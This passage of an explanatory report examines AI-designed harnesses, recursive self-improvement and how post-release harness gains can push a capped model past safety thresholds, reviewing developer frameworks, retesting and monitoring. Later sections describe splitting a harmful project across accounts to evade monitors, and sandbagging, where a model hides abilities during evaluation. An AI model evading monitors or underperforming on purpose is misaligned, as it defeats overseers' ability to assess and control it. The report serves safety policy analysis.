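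Fresh feedback is harder to classify because the model produces the attempts, but the tasks and scores come from outside. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, one fixed model solves tasks and then edits the harness it works in, including the part it uses to make those edits. Each of the first five rounds supplied 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks. Three separate searches with Sol ended within a point of one another, so the size of its gain is fairly reliable. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be noise, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score.

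The researcher then switched to tasks from a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, for two more rounds. On its image tasks, Sol gained another 10.4 points and GLM-5.3-Flash another 17.0, mainly from changes to how the harness shows images to the model. The new tasks exposed a weakness that the old ones rarely tested. A deployed system can keep improving this way as long as users bring new kinds of work, even if its gains on each kind level off.

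The starting harness in that experiment was only 49 lines long, and after five rounds the two stronger models had only matched Codex and Claude Code on the original benchmarks. The limit on new code also fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth, so the design partly accounts for the smaller edits late in the search, although the GPT models never reached the limit.

*From Grind to Grasp (2026)* offers a stricter test of internal growth. A system shows *recursive gain* if it helps produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

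Progress can speed up even while each improvement gets harder. Suppose all gains are the same size, but the second takes twice as many attempts as the first, the third takes three times as many as the first, and so on. If the number of attempts a developer can afford triples every month, the gains will still arrive faster and faster. The acceleration comes entirely from more spending or cheaper computing, since the loop itself has become less productive.

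### When feedback sustains itself

Economists have a condition for when improvement can accelerate without more help from outside. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI research as a whole. Let $A$ be *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when half as much training compute is enough to reach the same capability. Let $\dot{A}$ be the speed at which $A$ rises. The condition depends on an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

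$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{d \log \dot{A}}{d \log A}.$$

If people, computing and all other outside inputs stay fixed, the growth path depends on $\mathcal{E}$. When $\mathcal{E}$ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as $A$ rises, so acceleration is self-sustaining. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as $A$ rises, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as fizzling out.

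Growth that fizzles out in this sense can still be unbounded. If $\mathcal{E}$ stays at 0.5, for example, $A$ eventually grows roughly with the square of time, so its percentage growth rate falls, but it never stops growing. The 1/$n$ pattern behaves similarly, with an elasticity of about 0.38. A ceiling like the one at 25 appears only if the elasticity keeps falling as the total approaches that ceiling. The condition therefore tests for accelerating gains, which is a stronger requirement than unlimited gains.

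The simplest version of the model has two feedback loops. Existing methods make it easier or harder to find new ones, and better methods also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. If $C$ is AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ stands for the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

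The second term is a product, so one small factor can weaken the whole loop. For example, a model might write much better harnesses as it becomes more capable, but the loop will be weak if those harnesses hardly make it a better designer.

These elasticities can also fall, which would make the acceleration temporary. They can fall because AI doesn't improve some part of the system. If two necessary processes each use half the computing, making one of them free can only halve the total. They can also fall because there is limited room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can at most double its speed. Similarly, raising the delivery rate in DeepPlanning from 59% to 100% can raise the score by a factor of only 1.7 if the plans don't improve.

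Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most in areas where results are easy to check, such as elicitation. Harness design fits that description, so it may be one of the first areas where a spurt happens. Easy checking makes the early rounds fast, but it doesn't remove the limits that end a spurt.

They also make a rough estimate for AI research as a whole. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled per year, so they assume that a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency. In the benchmark data, capability on their scale rises by about 6.5% for each 1% increase in efficiency. Under these estimates, acceleration sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

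For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold increase in productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They have almost no direct data on how capability affects research effort. Their broader model adds economic loops, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more computing and data, which would be external growth for a harness search.

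The 15% threshold doesn't apply to a fixed model, because it depends on research being able to produce better training methods and new weights. A loop that edits only harnesses would need its own estimate of how much a better designer program increases the gain from the next round. The transfer test with Hyperagents comes closest to providing one, but it didn't measure whether each self-edit improved the program by as much as the last.

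## What automated design means for a cap on capability

One improvement is enough to lift a model past a cap if the model starts close to the limit, even if gains don't keep growing. Whether a new harness can get past a cap also depends on what the cap measures.

### What a cap can measure

A cap on training compute bars any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. A new harness doesn't change how many operations the training used, so the model can become more capable and still comply. Davidson and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. A regulator who tracks large quantities of AI chips could notice a training run like GPT-4's, for which the computing cost an estimated 30 to 90 million US dollars, but would miss an enhancement that needs hardly any chips.

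A cap on tested capability bars any model that scores above a set limit in an assessment. That score measures how the model performs in the assessor's harness. With a better harness, the model can exceed the limit while its recorded score stays the same, and nobody will know until someone tests it again.

A cap on the whole deployed system covers the model together with its prompts, tools, control code and safeguards. A new harness makes a new system that needs its own approval, so the rule also covers harnesses designed by AI. Enforcing the rule is harder and depends on who runs the harness. A company that sells the bookkeeper a finished invoice program controls everything in it. If the company sells access through an API, an interface that other programs can call, the bookkeeper's engineer can run a harness on her own computer, and the company sees only the requests and replies. If she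 has downloaded the weights, she can run the model herself without the company seeing any of its requests or replies.

Some thresholds already cover models with tools as well as models alone. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Critical, the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds, can apply to a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concludes that Astra meets this threshold because it can do this with the right tools and access. A model that falls short today could cross the same threshold once someone builds better tools for it.

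### The argument in four premises

The claim that a capped model can lift itself or another capped model above the cap rests on four premises:

1. Assessors measured the target model under some harness.
2. Someone can change the harness after the assessment.
3. A model that the cap permits can write the new harness.
4. The new harness improves the target by more than the safety margin.

If all four hold, the target exceeds the cap even though nobody has trained or released a model that an assessor would have rejected. The argument doesn't require compounding gains or a designer that improves itself.

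Developers accept that better scaffolding can increase what a model can do. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, the highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds keep improving. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls for suitable scaffolding and extra computation during tests, and warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

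How much automated design matters for a capability cap depends on how good the assessors' harness was. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly doubled with a better harness, so an assessor with only the weaker one would have badly underestimated the model's capability. But on Terminal-Bench, strong models with little more than a shell already come close to what a harness search can achieve.

The second premise holds for any model with downloadable weights and for most models behind an API. But a company that offers its model through an API controls part of the harness. For example, much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from keeping the model's hidden reasoning between requests, which a customer can do only if the company's service allows it.

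### Which models can write the new harness

The evidence for the third premise varies with the kind of harness. Small models have written skill files about as useful as those of much stronger models, but stronger models did far better than weaker ones when the designer could edit a whole codebase. A capped model can therefore probably supply good advice and simple loops, but whether it can supply the best complete harness is less certain.

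A cap may also fail to restrict models that design prompts, workflows and harnesses, because developers set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model held far below the biology threshold can still be an excellent programmer. The self-improvement category comes closest to covering harness design, but its lower threshold requires an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can write a useful skill file long before it reaches that level.

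Scoring harnesses is a bigger obstacle to automated design than generating them. The search needs a score for every attempt. In cybersecurity, a program can check whether an attack on a test network succeeded. In biology, the real test is laboratory work, which is slow and expensive, so a search would have to rely on substitutes such as written questions. It could then find a harness that does well on the questions but adds little in the laboratory.

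Someone could instead improve a harness on harmless tasks and reuse it for a dangerous one. How well this works is uncertain. The harness from *Agentic Harness Engineering* improved performance far more on the tasks used to develop it than on a different benchmark. One advantage for an attacker is that the designer model has no reason to refuse to make a general improvement, such as helping an agent keep better notes, even if it would refuse to plan an attack.

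### What enhancements were worth in 2023

The fourth premise needs an estimate of the gain. Davidson and colleagues collected such estimates for enhancements published up to 2023, which they sorted into five types. The table gives one example of each:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer learns to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on some tasks | 0.1% | unchanged |
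| Prompting | Examples prompt the model to reason step by step | about 9 on some tasks | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent called LATS searches a tree of possible programs | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

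Most of the enhancements studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Their one-time computing cost was usually below 1% of the cost of training the model.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases where an enhancement let a smaller model beat a larger one. For example, Toolformer, a smaller model that uses tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those questions, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. They did not significantly improve translation.

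This method can overstate the gains because researchers tend to report benchmarks on which their technique does well. The ninefold figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from a comparison with PaLM 540B, a large Google model that was easier to beat because it had too little training for its size. Estimates from other models were much lower. The method gives no figure for some tasks, because no amount of extra training would let a bare language model do them. For example, GPT-4 could plan and run chemical syntheses when it had web search, technical documentation and a robot that handles liquids.

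These estimates are a poor guide to what a new harness could add today. Leading models now routinely use tools and reason step by step, so a current assessment already includes those gains. The tool and data examples also involved changing the model's weights, so they don't show what a harness can do alone.

Newer experiments show another problem with a single figure. On LawBench, an optimized harness put GPT-OSS-20B ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B with one attempt per case, but not with 64. By Davidson and colleagues' method, the gain is therefore larger than the ratio of the two models' training compute with one attempt and smaller with 64. A compute-equivalent gain for a harness means little without the number of attempts.

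### A tenfold margin

Suppose a model would need ten times as much training compute to reach the cap. After the assessment, two enhancements appear. One improves the model as much as a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and the other as much as a 3-fold increase. Neither alone would bring the model to the cap, but together they might.

If the gains multiply, the total is 15 and the model is above the cap. If they overlap completely, because both fix the same failures, the total is only 5. Let $s$ be the factor that the second enhancement still adds once the first is in place. The model passes the cap if

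$$5s > 10, \quad \text{that is, if } s > 2.$$

| Second enhancement adds | Total gain | Tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (no overlap) | 15 | exceeded |
| 2.4 times | 12 | exceeded |
| 2 times | 10 | exactly used up |
| 1.2 times | 6 | holds |
| 1 time (complete overlap) | 5 | holds |

The values 2.4 and 1.2 come from estimates by Davidson and colleagues for Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific papers. That training was worth a factor of 5 on both GSM8K and the science and mathematics questions of MMLU. Adding a vote among many of the model's answers raised the total to 6 on GSM8K and 12 on the MMLU questions. Together, the two enhancements would therefore have stayed within a tenfold margin on GSM8K but exceeded it on MMLU.

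On a set of university course problems, adding the vote raised the estimate from 67 to 2,400. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, because the estimates depend on the assumption that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They suspect that combining enhancements for the same task usually brings diminishing returns. In AlphaCode, an early programming system, six successive techniques let a small model narrowly beat one that took about six times as much compute to train. If all six had contributed equally, each would have been equivalent to only about a 1.35-fold increase in training compute. The last technique slightly lowered the larger model's success rate.

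A tenfold margin is much safer if the assessors tested the model with a good harness than with a poor one. If their harness already included the fivefold enhancement, the model's assessed level includes it too, and only the second enhancement counts against the margin.

A developer can also build a margin into the tests by setting a low bar for success. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This protects well against a harness that makes a model more reliable, because a task whose success rate rises from 10% to 90% was already counted as passed. It does not protect against a harness that makes a task possible for the first time, because the model's success rate on that task in the assessment was zero.

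### How strong the argument is

The argument is most convincing for an open-weight model just below the cap, in a field such as cybersecurity where tools matter and programs can check results. The model's assessors might try a few dozen harnesses before release, but users can then try thousands over several years, and only one has to lift the model past the cap. Whoever finds that harness can publish it as a small file.

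Careful testing wouldn't always reveal the risk in advance. In the HotpotQA example, 128 attempts under the old harness never showed that the model could answer the question, but a small change to the second search was enough for it to do so. Claude Opus 5 made that change, but a much weaker designer might have noticed the same fault in the traces.

The main objection is that the third premise applies to assessors as well as attackers. If a capped model can write the new harness, the company can have that model, and any stronger models it has, write one before release. The margin then only has to cover the gains from later searches. Those gains often level off after a few rounds, and they are usually much smaller when the search starts from a good harness. Many of them also come from making the model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, which assessors can detect by allowing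 many attempts.

The improvement must also apply to the dangerous task. A better second search helps answer questions about film producers, but it might do little for someone planning a cyberattack. The harness searches discussed so far used tests of programming, office work, games and general knowledge, not a developer's tests for dangerous abilities. Their results therefore show that the fourth premise can be true for some model and task, but not how often it is true near a real safety threshold.

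On this evidence, a company can rely on its margin much more if it has already searched hard for better harnesses than if it has tested only one. In either case, it cannot know the largest possible gain. Davidson and colleagues called for research into whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling, because developers who knew the ceiling would know how large a margin they need.

### What developers and the EU require after release

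Companies' rules mostly apply to changes that the companies make themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, a new assessment may be necessary when the company launches a much more capable agent, adds major features to an existing model, allows customers to fine-tune it or releases its weights. The list doesn't include harnesses written by others. For those, OpenAI commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed, with no fixed schedule. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

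Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. A later version needs another full assessment if it has become more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The company checks for such a change after further training, so a customer's new harness would not trigger the check.

Google DeepMind keeps a margin by setting alert thresholds that are meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is using up the margin, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It can also consider capability improvements after the assessment when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. That criticism applies to the margin,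 because the framework doesn't specify its size.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of future progress, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to say exactly how large the buffer should be. A sixfold buffer would have kept the fivefold enhancement in the earlier example below the cap, but adding a second enhancement of only 1.3 times would have brought the total to 6.5 times and pushed the model over the cap.

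A later version of the policy, from 2025, required Anthropic to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic therefore had to allow for foreseeable improvements in harnesses, but not for surprising advances or for enhancements that only a few people had.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer has a trigger for accumulated enhancements. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when someone finds a better harness for an old one. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a new harness appears just after that date and the next report comes six months later, Anthropic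 may not have to account for the harness for about seven months.

The European Commission's code deals with later improvements more explicitly, through its required margin and updated safety reports, but it still relies on the developer finding out that the model's use has changed. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

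### Searching for better harnesses before release

The most direct remedy is for assessors to run automated design themselves. GEPA's searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost about US$14 each on average, and an 80-round run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about US$22,000. Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Assessors would need to use held-out tasks, repeat the search several times and measure success both on a single attempt and over many. They should also use the strongest designer they have, because an outsider may later use a designer stronger than the cap permits.

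A search can show that a dangerous harness exists, but it can't show that none exists. Assessors may also stop a search too soon. In one search on website tasks, a single edit in round 10 produced most of the total gain, so assessors who stopped after nine rounds would have missed that edit.

The model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI defines *sandbagging* as an ability and tendency to perform differently in a safety evaluation than in real conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A model that is both designer and target could hold back in both roles. Using a separate designer only partly solves this, since the target could still fail on purpose. OpenAI plans to either find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

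A successful search also creates the harness that the assessors were worried about. The harness is a small file that may work with other companies' models too, so the assessors then have to protect it.

### Testing again at intervals

Regular tests can catch improvements that nobody foresaw. How often they are necessary depends on the margin and on how fast harnesses improve. If the margin is a factor of $m$ and better harnesses multiply the gain by $r$ each month, the margin lasts

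$$T = \frac{\ln m}{\ln r} \text{ months.}$$

A tenfold margin would last almost 13 months if harnesses improved by 20% a month, less than 6 months at 50%, and just over 3 months if the gain doubled every month. These rates are illustrative. Davidson and colleagues recommended tracking the real rate so developers could use it to design their margins.

The formula assumes steady progress, which is the best case for regular testing, but actual gains often come in jumps. The search in *Agentic Harness Engineering* took about 32 hours, so a model could test below the cap one week and exceed it the next. More frequent tests would catch this sooner, but they leave less time for better ones. Anthropic gave this reason for moving from testing every three months to every six in 2024.

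Retesting also works only if someone can act on the result. A company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model therefore needs a large enough margin from the start.

### Controlling the system and the weights

Assessing the whole system lets a company take safeguards into account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating models and safeguards together at each stage, and asking whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. The company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing.

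A monitor can recognize a single dangerous request more easily than a series of harmless requests that are dangerous together. An attacker could divide a harmful project into small steps, as the Towers of Hanoi harness did with its puzzle, and spread them over several accounts or companies so that no monitor sees enough to recognize the purpose.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers watch for risky enhancements in API traffic and restrict features or the frequency of use in response. Limiting the number of calls would hamper harnesses that depend on many attempts, such as the agent that cost about 80 times as much per answer, but would barely affect a better prompt, which may need no extra calls.

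Keeping the weights private lets the company monitor how the model is used, which gives it a chance to notice and stop a harness. It also prevents outsiders from using soft prompts or retraining the model on their own computers. But it doesn't prevent anyone from writing a harness. GEPA, AFlow and Meta-Harness all work by sending text to the target and reading its replies, so their users don't need the weights.

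Google DeepMind expects AI research to be accelerated by systems of models integrated with workflows, not by a model alone, and counts this as a reason against the most burdensome protection for model weights at that threshold. By the same reasoning, a company should probably protect its best workflows too. Harnesses often work with models other than the one they were written for, so a leaked workflow could improve a competitor's model or a freely available one.

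### Limits on research

A government could also try to slow the discovery of better harnesses. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would include limits on recursive self-improvement. Regulators could also block internal training or deployment if they found the risk unacceptable. But such a law would not cover a loop that changes only the harness if it defined self-improvement as using AI to train better models.

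OpenAI's framework already has a limit based on results, the Critical threshold for self-improvement, which applies to a model that can fully automate AI research. One sign would be achieving an improvement as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A harness that takes one model slightly above a cybersecurity cap would fall far short of this threshold.

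A ban on the research itself would be difficult to enforce, since a prompt search costs little and needs no special hardware. It would also be hard to define, because ordinary users do the same kind of work. When the bookkeeper asks a model to study last month's errors and write a note about decimal commas, she is running one round of harness optimization. A narrower rule could forbid optimizing harnesses on tests of dangerous abilities outside approved laboratories. That rule would not affect the bookkeeper, but a general improvement developed on invoices could still help with dangerous tasks.
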